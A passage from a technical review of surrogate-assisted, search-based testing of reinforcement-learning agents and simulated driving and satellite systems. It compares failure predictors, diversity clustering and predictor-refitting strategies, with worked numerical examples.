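B dominates D, so the front consists of A, B and C. Selecting by failure score alone would pick A, which is almost a copy of an earlier test. The knee point, which is the best compromise on the front, is B. Moving from B to A would gain 0.05 in failure score but lose most of the distance, and moving from B to C would gain a little distance but lose almost half of the failure score.

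INDAGO-Nexus chooses its tests as follows:

1. It fills a population of 50 with configurations that failed during training.
2. It recombines and mutates them for up to 50 generations, using saliency to choose the mutations and keeping candidates on or near the Pareto front.
3. It tracks the hypervolume, which with two scores is the area of the region that the front dominates. If this barely changes over ten generations, the search has stagnated.
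4. It adds one candidate from the front to the archive and starts again with a new population.

The tool chooses all the archived tests before the agent runs on any of them. The archive starts empty, so the distance score doesn't penalise a copy of an old training failure unless the tool has already chosen something similar. A tester who wants only new failures could add the logged failures to the archive at the start.

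Bartlett and colleagues compared the tool with INDAGO's seeded genetic algorithm. They counted each cluster of failing trajectories as one unique failure. The table gives medians over 50 runs.

| Task | Tool | Unique failures | Input entropy | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | INDAGO-Nexus | 7 | 64% | 62% |
| Parking | INDAGO | 5 | 0% | 49% |
| Humanoid | INDAGO-Nexus | 1 | 0% | 0% |
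| Humanoid | INDAGO | 1 | 29% | 0% |
| DonkeyCar | INDAGO-Nexus | 5.5 | 57% | 72% |
| DonkeyCar | INDAGO | 3 | 62% | 34% |

INDAGO-Nexus found 40% more unique failures on Parking and 83% more on DonkeyCar. On Parking, it found fewer failures in total, 10 against 14.5. The DonkeyCar result varied widely between runs, with a median of 5.5 unique failures and an interquartile range of six.

There was no benefit on Humanoid. Each tool found one unique failure, though INDAGO found two failures in total against one, with more varied starting poses. With so few failures per run, no method could gain much variety.

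On Parking, the number of unique failures depended heavily on which candidate was finally picked from the front. In one version of the tool, picking the knee point gave 7 unique failures, while picking the candidate with the highest failure score gave 4, fewer than INDAGO, so adding a second score to the search was not enough by itself. On DonkeyCar, the highest failure score gave 6 unique failures and the knee point gave 5, so the paper's statement that the knee point is better in all scenarios doesn't hold for the number of unique failures.

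The paper also reports that INDAGO-Nexus reached its first failure up to 67% faster than INDAGO. INDAGO's times on Parking differed by only about 0.02% between typical runs, which suggests that these times mostly reflect a fixed search time. The gain may come from INDAGO-Nexus stopping its search when progress stagnates.

A comparison with INDAGO's hill climber would have been a harder test, because the hill climber's failures were already more varied than the genetic algorithm's. Xu and colleagues later tested the tools on a different Parking agent. INDAGO-Nexus found 5.7 novel failures per 50 tests, while a single INDAGO-type classifier found 5.4 with the genetic algorithm and 4.8 with hill climbing. So searching for variety hardly increased the number of novel failures.

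### When a good predictor leads back to the log

The clearest case of repetition is the seeded genetic search that Xu and colleagues ran on DonkeyCar with the DreamTest ensemble, where 33.0 of the 36.8 failures per batch were exact copies of old ones. The 3.8 novel failures covered only 1.1 behavioural clusters per run. Ranking with the same ensemble found 12.2 novel failures, which covered 4.8 clusters.

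Even the 36.8 failures are less impressive than they look. The finished agent still failed on 62% of the recorded failures that were re-run, so running 50 of those chosen at random would produce about 31 failures without any predictor or search.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the predictor was too accurate for this search. It correctly identified a dense region of failures around a road already known to fail, and the search stayed there. A less accurate predictor gives noisier scores, which might push the search towards other roads. If this is right, the same genetic search should find more novel failures with a less accurate predictor.

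| Predictor | AUPRC on DonkeyCar | Novel failures, ensemble | Novel failures, single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 0.422 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Polynomial | 0.304 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Kriging | 0.247 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Radial-basis network | 0.236 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Classifier | 0.235 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Regressor | 0.204 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

Among the ensembles, the classifier and the regressor fit the explanation, but the other three predictors don't, because they were less accurate than DreamTest and also found fewer novel failures. Among single models, DreamTest found more novel failures than any other predictor. None of the differences between the DreamTest ensemble and the other ensembles is statistically significant, so accuracy doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

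The design of the search may explain more of the repetition than the predictor's accuracy does. The genetic algorithm returns a high-scoring old failure unchanged if it finds no valid change that improves the score, and valid changes are hard to find on DonkeyCar. This could happen whether or not the predictor is accurate. Counting the exact copies that each predictor's search returned would help test this explanation.

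Xu and colleagues recommend switching to ranking or hill climbing in such cases. Their results support ranking, but hill climbing with the DreamTest ensemble found only 4.7 novel failures on DonkeyCar. A tester who wants to keep a seeded search could reject any candidate too close to a logged failure. If the tester rejected only exact copies, the search would probably produce near-copies instead.

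### How the number of clusters affects the comparison

Diversity results depend on how finely the researchers divide the failures. Biagiola and Tonella seem to have ended up with only two clusters in several cases. With two clusters, coverage averaged over ten runs is always a multiple of 5%, as are almost all their figures for Parking layouts, Humanoid trajectories and both DonkeyCar measures. If so, 100% coverage may mean only that the search found failures in both of two broad groups.

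In Parking, those clusters may not mean much to a developer. If the clustering used the raw numbers, the goal slot (1 to 20) and the start position (up to 10 units from the centre) would far outweigh the zeros and ones that mark parked cars. Two layouts with the same goal and start could then fall into the same cluster even if one lot was empty and the other had a car on each side of the goal.

Xu and colleagues repeat the analysis for every k from 2 to 40 to avoid relying on a single value. With ranking, DreamTest covered the most clusters for almost every k on Parking and Humanoid. On DonkeyCar, several other predictors covered more clusters when k was small, and DreamTest led when k was large.

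A larger k also favours whichever method found more failures. If n failures fall at random into k equally likely clusters, the expected number of clusters covered is

k(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)

On DonkeyCar, ranking found 12.2 novel failures with the DreamTest ensemble and 6.8 with the best rival. If both sets were equally varied, they would cover about 4.7 and 3.9 of five clusters, a lead of 20% for DreamTest. With 40 clusters, they would cover 10.6 and 6.3, a lead of 68%. DreamTest's advantage with many clusters may therefore be partly due to finding more failures. Its rivals' lead with few clusters is more surprising because they found fewer failures, and it suggests that their failures differed more in broad terms.

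Researchers could separate variety from quantity by drawing the same number of failures from each method before counting clusters. Ecologists do something similar when they compare species counts from samples of different sizes.

### Why a cluster is not a root cause

Xu and colleagues describe clusters as proxies for distinct faults, but a cluster may not correspond to exactly one fault. An agent that always turns too late may hit cars at opposite ends of the lot, so one weakness produces two clusters. Two cars may also leave the road at the same bend, one because it was going too fast and the other because the agent misread the camera image, and both failures would probably land in one cluster.

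Padding shorter trajectories with zeros can also affect the clusters. Suppose one robot falls at step 70 and another at step 200. Padding the shorter record creates a gap of at least 1 at each of the last 130 steps, because an upright robot's height is between 1 and 2. These steps contribute at least 11 to the distance between the two records, whereas the first 70 steps can contribute at most 8.4. The clusters may therefore mainly separate early falls from late ones, even if the robots lose their balance in the same way.

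On DonkeyCar, the two research groups cluster different data. Biagiola and Tonella use the car's position, so the same mistake on two differently shaped roads can look like two kinds of failure. Xu and colleagues use the car's distance from the centre of the road, which makes failures on different roads easier to compare but leaves out where they happened.

An experiment with a simulated lunar lander shows how much the result can depend on the choice of measure. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) used MAP-Elites, a search algorithm that divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the lowest-reward test in each cell. They described each landing by where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was descending. Unlike INDAGO-Nexus, their method runs every candidate in the simulator, so it can compare actual behaviour.

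By this measure, MAP-Elites found almost three times as many kinds of failure as random testing. But its failed landings ended in states that were up to 30% less spread out than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues think the craft touched down in many different places and then often hit the same edge of the terrain. These count as many failures if the developer wants to fix the landing, but as one if the developer wants to fix what the agent does afterwards.

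The choice of behaviour measures can also affect how many failures a search finds. Mazouni and colleagues tested a walking robot with novelty search, which looks for new behaviour and ignores the reward. It found 90% more failures than random testing with one pair of measures and about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites, which also favours low rewards, found 11.5% to 30% more than random testing with every pair they tried.

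A more direct way to look for shared causes is to retrain the agent on the failures from one cluster and see which other failures disappear. If training on crashes beside slot 3 also prevents those beside slot 18, the two clusters probably share a cause. Biagiola and Tonella gave their agents extra training on all of a method's failures at once, so their results can't show which clusters share a cause.

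## Retraining the predictor on simulator results during the search

INDAGO, INDAGO-Nexus and DreamTest fit the predictor only once, to the training log. If it wrongly gives high failure scores to one kind of parking layout, the search can keep choosing similar layouts even after the agent has passed dozens of them. A tester can avoid this by adding the results of the validation runs to the training data and refitting the predictor.

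Outside reinforcement learning, retraining the model during the search is normal. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) classifies 14 techniques that use approximate models to test driving systems and other complex machinery. Twelve refit the model as results come in, and the other two use models that engineers built by hand. One likely reason for refitting is that these systems usually have no training log, so nearly every example has to come from a new simulator run.

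### The loop

1. The tester fits a predictor to the results that already exist, such as the training log or a few random runs.
2. A search scores thousands of candidates with the predictor and proposes a small batch.
3. The tester runs the real agent on the batch in the simulator.
4. The tester adds all the results to the data, passes as well as failures.
5. The tester refits the predictor and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

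The new results come from the finished agent, so their labels aren't out of date, and they cover the high-scoring configurations, where prediction errors do the most harm. If the agent passes a layout that the predictor scored at 0.9, the refitted predictor should give lower scores to that layout and others like it, and the next batch will test different layouts.

Refitting corrects missed failures only if the tester also runs some candidates with uncertain scores.

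### Choosing by score or by uncertainty

Suppose three predictors score three layouts:

| Layout | Scores | Average | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |

A tester who wants a failure now should run A. Running B is less likely to produce a failure, but it will show which predictors are wrong. Neither rule selects C, so if all three predictors are wrong about C, only a random test is likely to reveal the mistake.

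Disagreement is a better guide than an average score near 0.5, because a layout can have such a score for two different reasons. The agent may really fail there half the time, or the predictors may not know. A rule called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) separates the two by estimating how much one run would teach the predictor:

information = H(average score) − average of H(each score)

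Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0 for a certain outcome. If ten predictors all score 0.5, the information is 1 − 1 = 0, because their scores don't differ. If five score 0.1 and five score 0.9, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Separating disagreement between predictors from randomness in the outcome matters for tasks like Humanoid, where the same pose can lead to different outcomes.

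*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses BALD, among other rules, to choose trials for real robots. It fits a Gaussian process (also called Kriging) only to the evaluation trials, not to the data that trained the robot's policy, and refits it as results come in. Because the aim is to learn how well the robot performs across all the conditions, BALD favours informative trials over likely failures. A tester who mainly wants to find failures would have to give the score more weight.

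### Checking only the predicted failures

*Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) presents ARIsTEO, a tool for very slow simulations. The main example is a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day. A test sets the temperatures of four components over the day, and the satellite fails if its orientation is ever more than 2 degrees off target.

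ARIsTEO's approximate model predicts the satellite's orientation at every time step, and the tool then checks the predicted values against the 2-degree limit. In one of the simplest versions, with a single temperature u, the orientation y is

y(t) = a₁y(t − 1) + a₂y(t − 2) + b₁u(t − 1) + b₂u(t − 2)

A single run is enough to fit the first version of ARIsTEO's model, because one simulated day contains about 2.8 million time steps. ARIsTEO searches the model for a violation, then checks the result in the real simulation. If the violation is real, the search ends. Otherwise, ARIsTEO adds the run to the data and refits the model.

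The tool runs the real simulation only when the model predicts a failure. A false alarm still provides a full day of data about the satellite, so refitting the model may also reveal failures it missed before, but the tool doesn't deliberately look for them.

Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo, which runs every candidate in the real simulation. They estimated that repeating the comparison properly on the satellite would take about 50 years, so they used five fast models and converted the number of rounds into the time they would take on the satellite. ARIsTEO found a violation in 48% of its attempts and S-TaLiRo in 24%. ARIsTEO's rate was therefore about twice as high, a difference of 24 percentage points, which the paper misreports as 24% more violations. Almost three-quarters of the difference comes from one model, a car's automatic transmission, where the success rates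 were 95% and 8%. ARIsTEO did no better than S-TaLiRo on two of the five models.

The paper also reports that ARIsTEO took 31% less time than S-TaLiRo. However, its average times of 19 hours for ARIsTEO and 25 hours for S-TaLiRo imply that ARIsTEO took 24% less time, or equivalently that S-TaLiRo took about 31% longer.

On the satellite, ARIsTEO found a violation of every requirement in about four hours, which covered roughly two simulations plus the fitting and searching. In the same time, S-TaLiRo found no violations of the two stricter requirements. But four hours is enough for only two or three simulations, so this is weak evidence of how the tools would compare over a longer test.

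### Running the uncertain candidates too

SAMOTA, from which Xu and colleagues took their three older types of predictor, deliberately tests candidates whose predictions are uncertain. *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) applies it to Pylot, a self-driving system, in the CARLA simulator, where each scenario takes 5 to 10 minutes. SAMOTA predicts how badly each scenario would violate each of six safety requirements, such as staying in lane and avoiding pedestrians.

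Each round has a global and a local phase. In the global phase, SAMOTA fits a Kriging model, a polynomial and a radial-basis network to all the results so far. It averages their predictions, giving more weight to the more accurate models. For each requirement the car hasn't yet violated, it then simulates the scenario with the worst predicted violation and the one for which the three models' predictions differ most. This phase takes at most 12 simulator runs.

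In the local phase, SAMOTA takes the most dangerous 20% of the scenarios it has run and groups similar ones. It fits a small model to each group, searches for the worst scenario according to that model, and runs that scenario in the simulator. A model can be accurate over a small region even if the same type of model would be inaccurate over the whole space. Ul Haq and colleagues found that fitting one model per group led to significantly more dangerous scenarios than fitting one model to the whole top 20%.

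In two hours, SAMOTA completed more than 800 generations of search, nearly all using predictions instead of simulations, while two genetic algorithms that simulated every candidate completed about five. SAMOTA found violations of significantly more of the six requirements. A randomly chosen SAMOTA run did better than a run of the genetic algorithm MOSA about 75% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

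Without earlier results to learn from, however, it was behind MOSA for the first 40 minutes. A database of earlier tests removed this delay but made no significant difference after two hours. The database apparently held 587 scenarios, which would take 49 to 98 hours to simulate, so building one just for a faster start would make no sense. A reinforcement-learning agent's training log could provide the same head start without extra simulation, although some of its labels would be out of date.

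### How often to refit

The clearest evidence on how often to refit the predictor comes from DSAGE, a tool that generates varied environments. In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Tjanaka and colleagues (2022) tested it on a trained maze-solving agent and a program that plays Mario levels.

In the maze task, one neural network predicts how often the agent will visit each square, and a second uses these predictions to predict the length of the agent's path. DSAGE uses both networks' predictions in a MAP-Elites search for solvable mazes to fill a grid, which is arranged by number of walls and length of the agent's path. The longest paths are failures in which the agent runs out of time. One of these mazes has very few walls, yet the agent gets stuck in the top half.

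In each round, DSAGE makes about 1.5 million predictions in 90 seconds. It then selects one maze from each block of neighbouring grid cells, runs the agent on the selected mazes and refits both networks. DSAGE needed about 34,000 evaluations to do as well as ordinary MAP-Elites did with 100,000. In Mario, it needed about 2,500 evaluations to reach a score that a search without a predictor reached after 5,760.

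These savings didn't require accurate predictions. In one check on the maze task, only 0.06% of the mazes landed in the exact grid cell that DSAGE had predicted.

Bhatt and colleagues also tried running every maze in the predicted grid. This used the same budget in 6 or 7 large rounds instead of about 220 small ones, and the share of the grid filled fell from 40% to 35% in the maze task and from 30% to 16% in Mario. Training the networks for longer in each large round recovered little of the loss in the maze task and none in Mario. Choosing mazes at random, with about as many small rounds as before, worked almost as well as choosing them evenly. So most of the benefit seems to come from correcting the predictor's errors more often.

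With the same number of evaluations, small rounds increased the time for a maze experiment from 4 or 5 hours to about 30, and for a Mario experiment from 2 or 3 hours to 12. But using a poor predictor in a few large rounds can be worse than using none. In Mario, a basic version with large rounds and no map of the agent's visits scored 29% lower than the search without a predictor.

### What held up in later tests

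Nejati and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on a different industrial system, a self-parking car, in scenarios where a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The method, NSGAII-DT, fits a decision tree to the results so far, uses it to find regions with many dangerous scenarios, runs a genetic algorithm inside those regions, and then refits the tree. It still simulates every candidate, so the benefit is that it finds more failures in the same simulation time.

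In five hours, the genetic algorithm found 1,733 distinct failures with the tree and 639 without it. The ratio of 2.7 is higher than the 1.8 in the original experiment on emergency braking. But two failures count as distinct if they differ in any input value, so a pedestrian who starts walking a hundredth of a second later produces a new one. Nejati and colleagues acknowledge that this definition can be too weak.

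Other results didn't replicate. In the original experiment, the solutions found with the tree were much more evenly spread between the competing goals of the search, but in the new one there was almost no difference. The tree's early lead in the overall quality of the solutions also disappeared by the end.

Nejati and colleagues also compared ARIsTEO's results from three years of a competition for testing tools. They found that its success rates were mostly stable and traced the largest changes to errors in the test set-up. In 2020, for example, ARIsTEO violated one requirement in all 50 attempts because someone had reversed a subtraction. It never violated that requirement after the correction. These results show that ARIsTEO's performance is fairly repeatable, but they include no version of ARIsTEO without the approximate model, so they can't confirm the twofold gain in the original study.

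### Screening with a cheaper simulator

A tester with two simulators can also save time by running some scenarios only in the faster one. SimFusion does this when its classifier predicts a chance above 0.8 that the two simulators will agree, and otherwise uses the detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues trained the classifiers for their three tasks on 592 scenarios that they had run in both simulators. SimFusion doesn't retrain the classifier during the search.

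The table shows the average number of failures confirmed in the detailed simulator after equal search time. The surrogate-assisted search predicts each scenario's fitness and simulates the scenario only if the prediction is too uncertain to distinguish a pass from a failure.

| Task | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate-assisted | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 76 | 164 | 247 |
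| Another car cuts in | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the search that used only the detailed simulator and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate-assisted search. It also used 31% fewer detailed runs than the detailed-only search.

Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gains to the classifier, but it seems to explain only part of them. In their own test, SimFusion's advantage over choosing the simulator at random was only 22% on the lane change, so random choice must have found about 36 failures. That is more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone found and about as many as the surrogate-assisted search found. Speed doesn't fully explain the gains either, because SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests than the detailed simulator did on the cut-in task.

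SimFusion also misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that the car had passed in the fast simulator and ran them in the detailed one. The car failed in 20% of the sampled emergency braking scenarios and 16% of the lane change scenarios. A tester could add such results to the classifier's training data to make the same mistakes less likely in later rounds.

Collecting the paired runs for emergency braking took 7.4 hours. Spreading that time over six searches raises the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. With only one search, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly longer than the 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone, so SimFusion saves time only from the second search onwards.

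The fast simulator would be a poor filter for tests that a failure predictor has already proposed. In the paired runs, it reproduced only 11% of the detailed simulator's failures on the first two tasks and 25% on the lane change, so dropping every proposed test that passes in the fast simulator could discard most of the tests that would fail in the detailed one.

### Fifty runs at once or in five rounds

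Suppose a tester has 50 validation runs and the search proposes two groups of parking layouts, A and B. The log has ten episodes from each group, of which eight failed in A and six in B, so their scores are 0.8 and 0.6. The finished agent has learned to handle A but still fails on 40% of B.

If the tester runs the 50 highest-scoring layouts at once, they all come from A and the agent passes every one. The table shows the average result if the tester instead runs ten at a time and, after each batch, recalculates each score as the share of failures among all the episodes so far.

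| Round | Score of A | Score of B | Group tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | B | 4 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | B | 4 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.47 | B | 4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | B | 4 |

The five rounds find 16 failures instead of none. Dividing the 50 runs equally between the groups in advance would find 10 without refitting, so testing more varied layouts is enough to get part of the gain. Refitting would not have helped if the predictor had been right about A.

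A third group, C, has only two episodes in the log, both passes, but the finished agent always fails there. C's score is 0, so the tester who follows the scores never runs it. If two runs in each round go to the least familiar group, C's score rises to 2/4 = 0.5 after the first round and 4/6 = 0.67 after the second. That is the highest score of the three, so the search moves to C.

Refitting works quickly here because the log is small. If the log had 100 episodes from A with 80 failures, ten passes would lower A's score only to 80/110 = 0.73, and it would take 34 passes to bring it below 0.6. A real Parking log has thousands of episodes, so ten new results could have almost no effect on the predictor unless the tester gives them more weight. In the 100-episode example, counting each new result ten times would lower A's score to 0.4 after the first round, as in the table. But an unlucky run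 in a non-deterministic simulator would then also count ten times.

The experiments on Parking, Humanoid and DonkeyCar described earlier all used fixed predictors, so they don't show how much refitting would help on those tasks. The time it would take is easier to estimate. Five rounds require four refits after the initial training. If a classifier trains in ten minutes, the refits add 40 minutes, which is longer than the 33 minutes that 50 Parking runs take at 40 seconds each. At 320 seconds per run, as in BeamNG, 50 runs take 4.4 hours and the refits add only 15%. Retraining an ensemble of ten DreamTest models four times would add about 13 hours on Parking. Frequent refitting is therefore practical only with small predictors, unless the tester can update the existing models instead of training them from scratch.

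Rounds also limit parallel testing. With 50 machines, the tester could finish all 50 BeamNG runs in just over 5 minutes, while five rounds of ten would take 27 minutes plus the refits and leave 40 machines idle during each round. With ten machines, the runs must be split into five batches anyway, so rounds add only the time for the refits. A sensible batch size is therefore the number of simulations the tester can run at once.
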